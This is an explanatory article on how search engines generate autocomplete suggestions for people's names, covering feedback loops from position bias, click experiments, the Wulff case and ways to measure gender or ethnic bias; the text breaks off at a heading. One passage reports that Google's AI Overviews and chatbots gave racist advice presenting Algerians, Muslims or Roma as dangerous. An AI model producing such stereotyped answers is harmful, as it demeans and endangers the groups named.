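# Discrimination and popularity in search suggestions for people's names

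## What a search engine suggests after a name, and where it comes from

Search suggestions are the queries that a search engine offers while someone is typing, or just after. Google calls its suggestions "predictions" and the feature that produces them Autocomplete. When someone types a person's name, a suggestion usually adds a word or two (the completion), such as "age" or "husband".

For *Auditing Search Query Suggestion Bias Through Recursive Algorithm Interrogation*, Haak and Schaer (2022) entered the names of 55 German politicians into Google in February 2022, then entered the suggestions themselves. The name of Annalena Baerbock, who had become foreign minister in December 2021, led to "address", then to "address private", then to "address private potsdam". The first suggestions for most of the politicians were more ordinary and much alike: "age", "twitter", "husband" or "spouse",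 "election", "income".

In that study, women's names drew slightly more political completions than men's and fewer place names, with no measurable difference in personal ones. By contrast, *Perception-Aware Bias Detection for Query Suggestions* (Haak and Schaer, 2026) found, in a larger collection, that women's names drew fewer political suggestions and that these appeared lower in the list. A crawler had recorded the suggestions from Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo twice a day over 34 months, beginning in 2017. On a score that gives more weight to higher positions, male politicians averaged 0.70 for political suggestions and female politicians 0.49.

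So the direction of the gap can change with the names and suggestions a researcher collects. But if a gap did prove reliable, would it mean that the search engine discriminates between women and men, or only that it counts what people type?

### Counting queries

A search engine keeps a query log, a record of what users typed, what it showed them and what they chose. The best-known public log comes from AOL, an American internet company, and holds about 20 million queries from some 650,000 users between March and May 2006. *Reducing Misinformation in Query Autocompletions* (2020) still took its test queries from that log. Google's log is private, but rival search engines in the EU are due to receive Google's query data from January 2027, according to Rijo (2026) in *Google drops live prices and trip dates in EU Search*. An outside auditor can see the suggestions but has to guess what the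 log contains.

The simplest way to turn a log into suggestions is to find every logged query that begins with the typed text and show the most frequent ones. Computer scientists call this most popular completion. Cai and de Rijke (2016), in *A Survey of Query Auto Completion in Information Retrieval*, give each query *q* a weight:

*w*(*q*) = *f*(*q*) / Σ *f*(*qᵢ*)

Here *f*(*q*) is the number of times *q* occurs in the log, and the sum runs over all queries in the log, so *w*(*q*) is the query's share of all searches in the log. The method takes the queries that start with the typed text and sorts them by weight.

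Suppose that Anna Keller is a politician and that a very small search engine has logged 1,000 searches, made up of five different queries:

| Logged query | Times typed | Weight | Begins with "anna keller"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| anna keller age | 400 | 0.40 | yes |
| anna keller husband | 250 | 0.25 | yes |
| anna keller tax plan | 150 | 0.15 | yes |
| husband of anna keller | 120 | 0.12 | no |
| anna kellermann | 80 | 0.08 | yes |

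A user who types "anna keller" sees the suggestions "age", "husband" and "tax plan", then the name of a different person, Anna Kellermann. The query "husband of anna keller" is more common than "anna kellermann", but it never appears because it does not begin with the typed name.

In this toy version, fame alone does not change the order of the suggestions. If every count for Anna Keller were multiplied by a thousand, the list would stay the same, so a politician does not get "tax plan" above "husband" merely by being well known. Fame does affect how much there is to count. Haak and Schaer gathered 800 different suggestions for Olaf Scholz, then the German chancellor, and 48 for Andreas Bovenschulte, the mayor of Bremen. For a private person whose name gets ten searches a month, one person repeating the same search could determine the first suggestion.

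The length of the list matters too. If the box has room for only two suggestions, "tax plan" is not shown, although it made up 150 of the 880 matching searches (17%). A small difference in how often people search for something can therefore determine whether it is suggested at all.

The method has no variable for sex, but it will still produce different lists for women and men if users type "husband" after women's names more often than they type "wife" after men's. *Quantifying gender biases towards politicians on Reddit* (2021) gives some reason to expect such a pattern. It analysed 10 million Reddit comments and found that people often refer to female politicians by first name and describe them in relation to their bodies, clothing or families, and do not treat male politicians in the same way. The amount of attention and the tone of the comments, however, suggested equal public interest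 in female and male politicians. People may well search for things they would never post, or the reverse, so searches may not show the same pattern. If they do, suggestions based on an accurate count of searches will reproduce it.

Counting past searches is also a respectable engineering choice. *Neural Methods for Effective, Efficient, and Exposure-Aware Information Retrieval* (2020) describes the method as an approximation to maximum likelihood, which here means using a query's share of past searches as the probability that the next user wants it. *Efficient and Effective Query Auto-Completion* (2020), which describes eBay's own system, reports that the method works well in practice for searches on the site. The method's main assumption is that future users will want the same things as past users.

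### What Google adds to the count

Google has never published its formula for search suggestions, but it says on its help page that its systems look for common queries that match the typed text and also consider the query's language, the user's location, trending interest and the user's past searches. Two people who type the same name at the same time may therefore see different suggestions.

Suggestions depend partly on the searcher's location. Google's blog gives the example of "driving test", for which the suggestions name different places in California and Ontario, and use "center" in California and "centre" in Ontario. Suggestions for a person's name can vary in the same way, since a footballer in one country might share a name with a convicted fraudster in another.

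Trends do more to break the link with plain popularity. Google says it may show a query on which interest is rising even when other matching queries are more common overall, as when a basketball team has just won a big game and people want that game more than the team's general page. The research literature has several ways of doing this. One that Cai and de Rijke describe is exponential smoothing, which forecasts the next count from the latest count and the previous forecast:

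next forecast = λ × latest count + (1 − λ) × previous forecast

The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly old searches lose weight. Suppose "anna keller resigns" has drawn 10 searches a day all year and "anna keller age" a steady 100. Then a rumour spreads, and 500 people search for the resignation in one day. With λ at 0.3, the forecast for "resigns" becomes 0.3 × 500 + 0.7 × 10 = 157, above the 100 for "age". Over the whole year, "age" still has about nine times as many searches. Whether Google uses anything like this formula is unknown, but any system that gives recent searches more weight will sometimes reverse the long-run order, and sudden interest in politicians' names is common.

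Some queries appear rarely or never in the log. Cai and de Rijke cite a figure that about 15% of the daily queries to one large search engine had never occurred before. For long queries, Google predicts part of the query instead of the whole. Few people type "the name of the thing at the front of a ship", but Google can predict the ending because many people type "the front of a ship". The literature review *Neural Information Retrieval* (2016) describes a more general method by Mitra and Craswell. They collected the most popular endings from all logged queries and attached them to typed text that the log did not contain, which can produce suggestions that nobody has ever searched for.

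Suppose a newly elected councillor's name is not yet in the log. A system that borrows endings from similar queries might suggest "husband" because it often follows names like hers, although no one has asked about her husband. Her list would then reflect what people ask about other women, which a plain count of searches for her name could not produce. Google's explanations do not describe borrowing from one person's name to another's, so this is a possibility to test.

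Google also says that it predicts some individual words and phrases partly from word patterns across the web, so text written by journalists and bloggers can influence what appears in the box. Web text can be a strong source of completions. *Reducing Misinformation in Query Autocompletions* compared completions built from the clickable text of web links with completions from the AOL log. The link text did better for queries of two words or more, with a best score of 0.443 against 0.366. (The score is the average of one divided by the position at which the right query appeared, so 1 would be perfect.) The log did better for shorter queries.

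Finally, Google takes things out, and it is particularly cautious about completions that might embarrass a named person.

These steps mean that suggestions are not ranked by popularity alone. "Husband" may appear second because many people have typed it after that name, because searches for it surged recently, because people type it after similar names, or because Google removed the suggestion that used to be second. Google says that Autocomplete does not simply display the most common queries. Haak and Schaer regard it as beyond doubt that suggestions derive from what other users in the same place and language search for, but concede that nobody outside Google knows exactly how.

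In May 2026 Google's *A new era for AI Search* announced a redesigned search box with AI-powered suggestions that "go beyond autocomplete", but it does not explain where those suggestions come from. The two studies of German politicians collected their data years before the redesign, so their results may not apply to the new search box.

### Suggestions, results and advertisements

A search for a name can put four different things on the screen, and only some of them learn from the same behaviour.

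Autocomplete suggestions appear under the search box as the user types. Google says they come mainly from searches that people have made. It does not mention clicks on the suggestions, but choosing one submits a search, so the system could learn from its own output in a feedback loop. Some research systems learn directly from what users pass over. Cai and de Rijke describe one from 2015 that treats a completion near the top of the list as less likely to be what the user wants once the user has skipped it.

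Related searches appear on the results page after the user submits a query. They need not begin with the typed text, so they could include "husband of anna keller", which simple completion would miss. Neither of Google's explanations of Autocomplete covers related searches, so an auditor should not assume that they follow the same rules as Autocomplete.

Ranked results are links to web pages written by other people. According to Google's *How results are automatically generated*, their order depends partly on what the user typed, where the user is and which settings the user has chosen, and partly on how relevant and easy to use each page is and how much expertise its source has. Clicks also affect the order. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) in the government's antitrust case against Google discusses them at length, in passages reproduced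 in Search Engine Roundtable's *New Court Docs*. Google records which link a user clicks, how long the user hovers over it and how quickly the user comes back. It trains a ranking system called Navboost on 13 months of queries and clicks from users worldwide, an amount that Bing would need more than 17 years to gather. Clicks are an imperfect guide to what users want, partly because users tend to choose whatever is near the top, a habit called position bias.

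Unlike an autocomplete suggestion, an advertisement comes from an advertiser, who pays for it, writes the text and chooses which searches it should appear beside, which can include a person's name. Search engines usually earn money per click, so they commonly favour advertisements that people are likely to click. An offensive advertisement beside a name might therefore come from the advertiser's choice of words, from the clicks of earlier users, or from both.

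In an audit, evidence about one of the four does not automatically apply to another. The court's findings on clicks concern search quality and ranking, and they do not establish that Autocomplete places "husband" higher because people click on it.

### Why people's names are a special case

Unlike most search terms, a first name usually reveals a person's sex, and a full name often hints at ethnicity or religion. People make these guesses automatically and sometimes get them wrong. A system that learns from their searches can pick up the associations they attach to these guesses, even if no engineer enters anyone's sex or religion as data.

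People also search for names when they have a decision to make about someone. Employers look up applicants, landlords look up tenants, and many people look up a first date. They see the suggestions before they open any page. In 2012 Bettina Wulff, the wife of the former German president Christian Wulff, took legal action against Google because searches for her name produced suggestions related to "escort" and "prostitution". Google says it has a policy on names, which dates from 2016, because it does not want people "forming an impression about others solely off predictions".

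Several people may share a name, so the name an auditor types in, called the root name, does not always produce suggestions about the person the auditor has in mind. Haak and Schaer had to drop Gerd Müller, a former federal minister, from their analysis because most of the suggestions were about the much more famous footballer.

A base rate is how common something is before any comparison between different people's lists begins, such as how often people search for a name at all, or how often they add "age" to the name of any politician. If "age" is popular after everybody's name, its place at the top of one woman's list is not evidence of how the system treats women.

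Haak and Schaer use "bias" to mean a systematic difference between groups in the topics that the suggestions cover, whatever the cause. Discrimination is the stronger claim that the group a name appears to belong to has itself changed the suggestions, beyond what searches for that particular name would explain.

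## How clicks feed back into suggestions

When someone picks a suggestion, the search engine runs that search and logs it like any other. Suppose someone types "anna keller" with nothing particular in mind, sees "age" at the top of the list and taps it. The log now holds one more search for "anna keller age". The next time the engine counts its log, "age" will look slightly more popular, partly because the engine had put it first, and the next visitor will see it first again.

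A system that only counts queries can feed clicks back into its suggestions without recording clicks, if it counts a query picked from the list the same as one typed in full.

Other systems learn from the choices directly. *Synthetic Prefixes to Mitigate Bias in Real-Time Neural Query Autocomplete* (Rajan, Verma and Liu, 2025) describes one that Walmart built for its online shop. When a shopper types a few letters, the system fetches the 50 most popular matching queries, and a small neural network ranks them. The engineers train the network on past sessions, marking the query the shopper chose as right and every other query on the list as wrong. A suggestion in eighth place therefore counts as rejected even if the shopper never looked at it. The retrained network may rank it lower still, where even fewer shoppers will see it.

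### What the antitrust case revealed

Outsiders can't easily tell whether Google's Autocomplete works in either of these ways. The best public evidence on what Google learns from its users comes from the US government's antitrust case, and nearly all of it concerns web results.

In *United States of America et al. v. Google LLC* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled that Google was an illegal monopolist. The judge quoted an internal Google document about the source of the company's "magic": "If a document gets a positive reaction, we figure it is good." Google takes a negative reaction to mean that the page is probably bad.

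Google trains its ranking system Navboost on 13 months of queries and clicks. Until 2017 it used 18 months. Engineers at the trial called Navboost a memorisation system. It pairs each query with the pages that people clicked after entering it, so if most people who search for "anna keller" click on her party's website, Navboost can move that website up for the next person. Clicks from a scandal drop out of the training data after 13 months, but the pages people clicked may still rank high because of the scandal, and newer clicks on them stay in the data.

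A system that memorises clicks has little data on names that few people search for. Google's newer ranking systems, such as RankBrain, can generalise from queries with many clicks to queries with few. They still learn from user data, but they use about a billion examples, whereas the older systems used up to a trillion. In principle, a little-known person's results could therefore depend partly on how people behaved after searching for someone else.

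Google's Navboost ranks web pages, so an auditor cannot cite it as proof that Autocomplete learns from clicks. The 2024 ruling mentions Autocomplete only in passing, citing testimony that Google uses query data to improve spelling, synonyms and autocomplete. The court distinguishes query data (what people search for) from click data (what they do with the results). The testimony therefore supports the simpler loop, in which searches shape suggestions and suggestions lead to more searches. This loop would be weaker if Google discounted searches that began with a suggestion, but the ruling does not address whether it does.

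Another hint comes from the court's later ruling on remedies, which describes Glue, a huge query log that contains Navboost's data and also covers features such as images and maps (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025). The court lists "query interpretation and suggestions, including spelling correction" among Glue's contents. That could include Autocomplete, or only the corrections that Google offers after a misspelt search.

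The court ordered Google to share the data behind Glue with qualified competitors, who might be able to find out. Both sides have appealed, and Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that they asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026.

### Noticing and wanting

A click on a suggestion depends on where it stands as well as on how many people want it. Researchers who study web results express this with a short formula, which they call the examination hypothesis:

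probability of a click = probability that the user notices the item × probability that the user wants it

Two completions might each get a click from 20% of the users who notice them. If 90% of users notice the first place on the list and 15% notice the fifth, the completion in first place gets a click from 18% of all users and the one in fifth place from 3%. A system that used clicks to measure demand would rate the first completion six times as popular as the other. Engineers can correct for this, but only if they have a good estimate of how many people notice each place.

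That estimate may vary by query. *Revisiting the Examination Hypothesis with Query Specific Position Bias* (2010), which analyses clicks on web results in a commercial search engine's logs, reports that the strength of this bias varies with what people are trying to find. A voter who wants a minister's office address might read the whole list of suggestions or ignore it, while someone idly curious about the minister might pick the first suggestion. If people tend to look up women and men for different reasons, being listed first could bring a suggestion more extra clicks for one group than for the other.

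How strong is position bias in completion lists? Three studies from 2014 give numbers, and they fit together well.

Mitra, Shokouhi and colleagues (2014), in *On User Interactions with Query Auto-Completion*, studied about 1.6 million queries from a week of Bing's log. People used the second suggestion less than 40% as often as the first. This could be position bias, or Bing might be good at putting the right suggestion first, and the researchers say they cannot separate the two explanations with their data. They also found that about 38% of uses of suggestions came just after the last letter of a word, and almost 15% more came after the following space. Someone who has just typed a surname is at that point, so the suggestions shown under a full name probably get a good deal of use.

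*A Two-Dimensional Click Model for Query Auto-Completion* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2014) used a Yahoo log of every keystroke and every list of suggestions shown. The top two suggestions received 75.4% of clicks in about 125,000 sessions on personal computers, and 77.5% on the iPhone 5. Some of this could be because the ranking put the suggestions people wanted at the top.

The keystrokes also showed that people often pass over the query they later choose. In 60.7% of the computer sessions, the query that the user clicked had been among the top three on an earlier list. One user who chose "obamacare healthcare bill" had typed past three lists that contained it. Perhaps people who type fast don't look up. Li and colleagues therefore add a term to the formula for whether the user looks at the list at all. To click a suggestion, the user has to look at the list, look far enough down to see the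 suggestion, and want it.

A ranking system performs worse when its training ignores whether users looked at the suggestions. When the researchers trained a system on every list, counting each list the user had typed past as a set of rejections, it scored 0.436 on the average of one divided by the right query's position, below the 0.447 for ranking by plain popularity. The same system scored 0.514 when trained only on the last list before the click, which the user had certainly looked at. A suggested completion for a person's name can therefore collect thousands of apparent rejections from people who never saw it.

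Neither log could show what would happen if only the order of the suggestions changed. Hofmann, Mitra and colleagues (2014) tested this in *An Eye-tracking Study of User Interactions with Query Auto Completion*. They tracked the eyes of 25 people who were each given 14 things to look up, such as the date Arnold Schwarzenegger became governor of California. The search engine's suggestions appeared in their normal order for about half of the tasks and in random order for the rest. None of the participants noticed that some of the suggestions had been shuffled.

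Participants looked at the list in much the same way whether the suggestions were in the engine's normal order or shuffled. In the normal order, they spent an average of 555 milliseconds on the first suggestion and 24 on the last. With the list shuffled, they spent 524 milliseconds on the first. They chose the top suggestion for 16.3% of their queries in the normal order and 16.9% in the shuffled order.

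That is strong evidence that position attracts clicks by itself, at least among these 25 people, many of them computer scientists. But they may still have been selective, because they seemed to use suggestions less when the list was shuffled. The estimated share of queries that came from suggestions fell from 29% to 19%, although a drop of that size could be chance in such a small study. Those who used the shuffled suggestions chose different ones, and participants then opened about 17% more web pages to finish their tasks. So the order of the list seems to have affected which queries people sent, and possibly how well those queries worked.

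Rajan and colleagues provide a more recent measure of the gap between what people click and what they type. Their second source of data was full queries from searches made without autocomplete. They cut these short to imitate half-typed queries, so "black leather jacket" might become "black l", and trained the network to recover the rest. They then compared each version of the network with Walmart's existing system, both on suggestions that shoppers had picked and on queries from the general search log.

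| Training data | Change in predicting picked suggestions | Change in predicting general searches |
|---|---|---|
| Picked suggestions only | +1.5% | −1.6% |
| Typed queries only | −2.7% | +1.2% |
| Half of each | +0.6% | +0.2% |

The network trained only on picked suggestions got better at predicting picks and worse at predicting searches in general. The reverse happened to the network trained only on typed queries. This could be because the list changes what people search for, or because people who type or paste a whole query want different things from people who use the list. Shoppers looking for jackets may also behave differently from people looking up a politician, and the measured differences are small. Still, the table gives auditors a reason not to treat clicks on suggestions as a record of what people wanted before they saw the list.

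### How an old lead survives

A little arithmetic shows what position bias can do to a name. Suppose that a share *s* of users take the top suggestion whatever they meant to type, and that everyone else searches for what they had in mind. Let *p* be the true demand for the completion at the top, meaning the share of users who would have searched for it without any suggestions. Its share of the logged searches is then:

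logged share = *s* + (1 − *s*)*p*

If *s* is 0.3 and *p* is 0.52, the logged share is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.52 = 0.664, or about 66%. If there are only two completions, true demand is split almost evenly between them, but one looks about twice as popular as the other in the log.

As long as *s* stays the same, the leader's logged share settles at 66% instead of continuing to grow. But the loop keeps the leader in first place even after most users prefer the rival. Its logged share stays above one half until its true demand falls below (0.5 − *s*)/(1 − *s*), which is about 29% when *s* is 0.3. By then about 71% of users would rather have the rival, and the engine has been showing them the wrong completion first since the leader's demand fell below 50%.

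Suppose Anna Keller has a colleague, Lena Albers. Today, 35% of the people who look up either woman want to know about her divorce and 65% want to know about her tax plan. The only difference is that nobody wrote about Albers's divorce, whereas newspapers wrote about Keller's for a month three years ago, and "divorce" rose to the top of her suggestions.

| | Anna Keller | Lena Albers |
|---|---|---|
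| True demand for "divorce" today | 35% | 35% |
| Top suggestion | divorce | tax plan |
| Logged share of "divorce" | 54.5% | 24.5% |
| Logged share of "tax plan" | 45.5% | 75.5% |

Keller's list still begins with "divorce", and will until demand for it falls below 29% or something else changes the order. People want exactly the same things from searches for Keller and Albers, but an auditor who compared the two lists would find a difference. An auditor who obtained the log would also find one, because "divorce" has more than twice the share for Keller that it has for Albers.

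The formula would treat two men in the same way, and the loop would keep "budget" on a woman's list just as well if her big news story had been about a budget. But if newspapers had covered female politicians' marriages more than male politicians', the loop could keep women's and men's lists different long after the coverage had evened out.

The eye-tracking study suggests that an *s* of 0.3 may be too high. When the list was shuffled, people took the top suggestion for 16.9% of their queries. Some of them presumably wanted it, so the share who would have taken whatever came first was probably no more than about 17%. At that level, the leader loses its place when true demand for it falls below 40%, which is still a sizeable advantage. But the participants had a specific question to answer. Someone who types a name out of curiosity has less reason to resist the first suggestion, so *s* could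 be higher for such searches. If it reached one half, the leader would keep its place however far demand fell.

The example also leaves out trends and removals, either of which could push an old story out of the suggestions. It includes only two possible completions, but most names have more.

An engine that still counts old searches can produce the same result without a feedback loop, and the two cases look alike from outside. If it gave every search since 2010 equal weight, the month of divorce stories could keep "divorce" at the top of Keller's list even if nobody used a suggestion. The example shows a loop only if the engine relies on recent searches, so that the original surge no longer counts and only searches made through the suggestions keep "divorce" ahead.

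### Whether negative suggestions draw extra clicks

So far, *s* has been the same for every completion. But perhaps "scandal" tempts people who would have ignored "age".

Robert Epstein, an American psychologist and a prominent critic of Google, has spent years testing this idea. For *Can Search Suggestions Impact What We Search for Online* (2017), he ran several experiments, each with 300 people from across the United States. *The Search Suggestion Effect (SSE)* (Epstein, Mohr and Martinez, 2018) reports that in these experiments, negative suggestions drew far more clicks than neutral or positive ones. In some demographic groups, where the suggestion also fitted what people already believed, negative suggestions drew 10 to 15 times as many clicks. The higher the negative suggestion was on the list, the more clicks it got.

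The 2018 paper then describes an experiment on votes. The researchers told 661 Americans a little about two candidates for prime minister of Australia and asked whom they preferred. Most participants then saw a mock search engine with one candidate's name already in the box and four suggestions underneath. Clicking a positive suggestion led to search results that favoured that candidate, while clicking a negative one led to results that favoured the opponent. A control group saw no suggestions and went straight to the results. Everyone could read for up to 15 minutes before answering the same questions again.

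| What participants saw | Shift in support for the candidate |
|---|---|
| No suggestions, favourable results | +37.1% |
| Four positive suggestions | +35.6% |
| Three positive, one negative | +1.8% |
| Four negative suggestions | −43.4% |

In the mixed group, the single negative suggestion received more than 40% of the clicks, compared with the 25% expected if people had chosen at random. The other three suggestions received less than 20% each on average, so the negative one drew a little more than twice as many clicks as a typical positive one, far fewer than 10 to 15 times as many.

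The researchers add 35.6 and 43.4 to reach a much larger conclusion, that suggestions could turn an even split among undecided voters into 90 to 10. In the experiment, however, most of the persuasion came from the web pages. People who saw four positive suggestions shifted about as much as people who saw none and went directly to the same kind of results. Suggestions mattered because the researchers had linked each type of suggestion to a set of one-sided pages. A real search for a candidate's name and "scandal" might bring up accusations, denials and an encyclopedia entry, and a real voter has usually heard of the candidate. The 90-to-10 figure also requires an engine to show only positive suggestions for one candidate and only negative ones for the other.

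The clicks are more useful than the votes for an audit, but they too come from an artificial setting. The participants knew almost nothing about the candidates and had no question of their own, which is when a startling word is most likely to draw clicks. They also saw four suggestions, the number that Epstein and colleagues consider best for steering people. The same researchers report that Google switched from four to ten on computers in October 2017. A negative suggestion on a longer list competes with more alternatives and may appear lower down.

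Epstein and four other co-authors later published a journal version in *Computers in Human Behavior*, volume 160 (2024). He told the Daily Caller News Foundation that it also found far more clicks on negative suggestions than on neutral or positive ones.

Some criticism of Epstein concerns a different claim, that Google hid negative suggestions about Hillary Clinton before the 2016 presidential election. His evidence included a comparison with Bing and Yahoo, which showed more negative suggestions about her. The search-marketing agency iPullRank objected, in *Dr. Epstein, You Don't Understand How Search Engines Work*, that Yahoo gets its search technology from Bing, so the two are hardly independent, and that Bing's users are older than Google's and may search for different things. The agency offers no proof that older users searched more for negative information about Clinton, and it is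 not a neutral party, since its business depends on search engines. But it is right that two engines' suggestions may differ because their users differ. This criticism does not affect the experiments on clicks.

If negative completions attract extra clicks, they will keep the top position more easily. Suppose that 30% of users take the top suggestion when it is neutral and 40% take it when it is negative. The neutral completion loses its lead when true demand for it drops below 29%, while the negative one keeps its lead until true demand drops below 17%. A week of bad press could then affect the suggestions for a name for longer than a week of good press. Whether this happens more to some groups than to others would depend on whose troubles the newspapers cover, and on whether people find the same accusation more tempting to click beside some names than beside others. Epstein's Australian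 experiment was not designed to test for such differences between groups.

### The Wulff affair

Bettina Wulff took legal action against Google in 2012 over suggestions such as "escort". Haak and Schaer describe her case as a feedback loop. They say media attention led more people to search for the defamatory suggestions and click on them, which strengthened the suggestions. They call this a Matthew effect, after the verse in the Gospel of Matthew in which those who have much receive more.

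Haak and Schaer's account is plausible, but they give no search counts to support it. If it is right, the attempt to remove the suggestions may have helped keep them there. The account also combines two causes. People who read about the lawsuit could have typed "bettina wulff escort" in full, in which case news coverage alone would have kept the suggestion near the top, even if nobody had ever clicked on it. Others might have typed only her name, perhaps to see what Google would suggest, and then clicked, so their searches would have depended on the list of suggestions as well as the news coverage.

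Google could have separated the effect of the suggestion from that of the news by hiding "escort" from a random half of its users for a few weeks. The news would have reached both halves equally. If 10,000 people in each half had typed her name, 1,500 of those shown the suggestion might have searched for it, compared with 400 of those not shown it. The suggestion would then have been responsible for about 1,100 of the 1,500 searches.

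Even that would not prove that the loop sustained the suggestion, because 400 searches might be enough to put it on the list. To find out, Google would have to rank the completions again using only searches from the half that never saw "escort". If the suggestion dropped off the list, it had depended on the clicks it attracted; otherwise, public curiosity was enough to keep it there, however many searches the clicks added.

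Ordinary search records could also help, if they include whether a user typed a query in full or picked it from the suggestions. Typed searches for the rumour should have fallen as the news coverage died down. If picked searches stayed high for months afterwards and the suggestion kept its place, that would be evidence of the feedback loop, provided the engine was no longer counting searches from the height of the affair.

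An outsider has neither kind of record but can use word order as a rough substitute. The suggestions shown when someone types "bettina wulff" can encourage searches for "bettina wulff escort", but they have little effect on searches for "escort bettina wulff", which starts with a different word. People may prefer to put the name first anyway, so a gap between the two at any one moment is weak evidence that suggestions matter. But if searches for both rose with the news and only those for "bettina wulff escort" stayed high after the news had passed, the suggestions would be the more likely cause.

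## What could explain a difference between names

Bettina Wulff's case concerned one name, but an auditor who compares hundreds might find that women's names get more suggestions about family than men's names do. The cause could be the people named, the users who search for them, the search engine, or someone trying to influence the engine.

### Possible causes

The people may simply have different jobs, or have been in the news for different reasons. A finance minister's name brings up "budget", while a television presenter's brings up "husband". If the sample contains more female presenters and more male ministers, the women's lists will look more personal even if users and the engine treat both sexes alike. If this explains the gap, it should shrink when the auditor compares people who have the same job and similar news coverage. A change of office is an even better test. If a woman takes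 over the finance ministry from a man, and within a few months her name brings up the suggestions that his used to, the job probably explains most of them.

Users may also search for different things about women and men who do the same job, and suggestions based on an accurate count of searches will reproduce that difference. A matching gap in the searches that users typed in full, without help from the suggestions, would be evidence of this. Even a perfect match would not prove that the users were prejudiced, since they may be searching for a minister's husband because he is in the news, for example for winning a government contract.

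The engine may instead exaggerate patterns in users' searches, for example because position bias keeps an old completion at the top. If so, family completions would make up a larger share of suggestions than of unprompted searches, and by a wider margin for women than for men. An engine also learns more slowly about names that few people search for, so if one group's names are rarer, the gap between groups should partly close as searches accumulate.

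Search engines can also create differences between names by removing suggestions. In *Ten years on, search auto-complete still suggests slander and disinformation*, Kayser-Bril (2020) describes a test by the research organisation AlgorithmWatch of 33 phrases about seven people and five groups, such as "Angela Merkel ist" and "the French are", on four search engines. Together the engines returned almost one slanderous or demeaning suggestion per query. Only Google seemed to block suggestions for some groups that face institutional discrimination. If it does the same for names, an auditor who counts offensive suggestions will find fewer for the protected groups, regardless of what users type. A filter may be the cause if a popular completion is missing for every name in one group but close synonyms still appear.

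Some people try to change the suggestions on purpose. Kayser-Bril reports that companies pay workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, to search for chosen terms in order to push unflattering suggestions lower. An auditor might suspect this if a completion rises or falls suddenly, without any related news, on one search engine and for only a few names. Such a campaign is unlikely to produce a gap across hundreds of names, but it could easily distort a sample of twenty. If people in one group can better afford to pay for searches, their names may end up with fewer unflattering suggestions.

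The remaining explanation is that a language model can pick up stereotypes from the text it learns from, without any clicks or searches. In August 2026 several people tested AI Overviews, the answers that Google's language model writes at the top of the results page. Tangermann and Christian (2026), in *Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist "Advice" About Being Alone With Certain Groups of People*, searched for "I'm alone with an African" and were told to lock the door and call the emergency services if they felt unsafe. *Face aux algériens ou aux gitans, Gemini, ChatGPT et Claude présentent des biais racistes* (Saliou, 2026) describes a French comedian's similar test, in which a woman alone with an Italian was told to enjoy his charm while trusting her intuition, but the answer for a woman alone with an Algerian soon gave the police's number. The problem is not limited to Google, since Saliou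 also tried the chatbots Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude, and all three presented Roma people as dangerous.

These answers are not very stable. Bhaskar Mitra got a harmful answer for "muslim" but not for "christian" or "hindu". His *Reflections on Google's AI Overview for "am alone with a muslim" query* (2026) notes that other users reported harmful answers about other religions, and that the results almost certainly vary with place, time and user, and perhaps with chance. Google has since corrected the answers, according to *Google corrige busca com IA* (Fraga, 2026).

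Saliou attributes the stereotypes to the way companies build language models. The reports do not involve learning from clicks, and the tests used nationalities and religions, not personal names. But Google's new search box has AI-powered suggestions, and a model that associates Algerians with danger might make the same association with a typically Algerian name.

An auditor could use invented names, which nobody has searched for, to look for differences that searches for the names themselves can't explain. If the engine suggested "arrested" more often after invented Algerian names than after invented Italian ones, the difference might have come from a language model's training text, or from suggestions the engine borrowed from searches for similar names. If users seldom type "arrested" after the names of real Algerians, the training text is the more likely source.

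### Three ways to measure a difference

The simplest measure is the raw gap, which compares everyone in one group with everyone in the other:

raw gap = share of group A's suggestions that are of a given kind − the same share for group B

The adjusted gap compares like with like. The auditor sorts the names into categories, such as national and local politicians, takes the gap within each category and averages the results:

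adjusted gap = Σ *vₖ*(*aₖ* − *bₖ*)

Here *aₖ* and *bₖ* are the two groups' shares within category *k*, and *vₖ* is the weight the auditor gives that category. The weights add up to 1.

Amplification compares suggestions with demand:

amplification = share of suggestions ÷ share of unprompted searches

A value of 1 means that a kind of completion is as common in the suggestions as in what users search for by themselves.

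Suppose an auditor collects ten search suggestions for each of ten women and ten men, and counts how many are about family. Eight of the women and two of the men are national politicians.

| | Suggestions | About family | Share of suggestions | Share of unprompted searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, national | 80 | 24 | 30% | 20% |
| Women, local | 20 | 2 | 10% | 10% |
| Men, national | 20 | 6 | 30% | 30% |
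| Men, local | 80 | 8 | 10% | 10% |

Family suggestions make up 26 of the women's 100 suggestions and 14 of the men's 100, so the raw gap is 12 percentage points. The adjusted gap is zero because women have the same share as men among both national and local politicians. Amplification is still 1.5 for national women and 1 for everybody else, because users ask about the families of national politicians less often when the politician is a woman, but the engine shows family suggestions equally often for both sexes.

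Three auditors could therefore do the arithmetic correctly and reach different conclusions. One could report that women get nearly twice as many family suggestions as men, another that the engine treats women and men alike, and a third that it exaggerates interest in women's families.

The ratio of 1.5 could also arise without a feedback loop, because each suggestion on a list of ten takes up a tenth of the space, whether it accounts for 40% of searches or 2%. Three family completions can fill 30% of a woman's list while making up only 20% of the searches for her name. To check, the auditor could work out what list a plain count of unprompted searches would have produced. If family completions fill 30% of that list too, the exaggeration comes from giving all ten suggestions equal space, and the engine may have counted the searches correctly.

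A different difficulty with the adjusted gap is deciding what to adjust for. The textbook chapter *Testing discrimination in practice* discusses an experiment by Ian Ayres and Peter Siegelman, who sent 38 testers to bargain for cars at about 150 American dealerships. The testers were of similar age and education, wore similar clothes and followed a script. Black men still received final offers about $1,100 higher than white men did. But suppose that dealers also charge more to customers whose clothes or manners they associate with Black people. Because the testers dressed and behaved alike, the experiment would not have measured that part of the discrimination.

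The chapter suggests that controlling for many attributes arguably gives a lower bound on discrimination. Another approach is to let Black and white testers bargain as they naturally would and measure the raw difference in their results. The chapter presents both approaches as valuable and neither as better.

Politicians' names raise the same problem. If parties tend to put women in charge of family policy and men in charge of finance, matching ministers by department removes the effect of those appointments from the difference between women's and men's suggestions. This makes sense when studying what Google did, since Google did not appoint the ministers, but less sense when studying whether voters who look up female politicians see a more domestic picture of them than of male ones.

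### The dispute over "juif"

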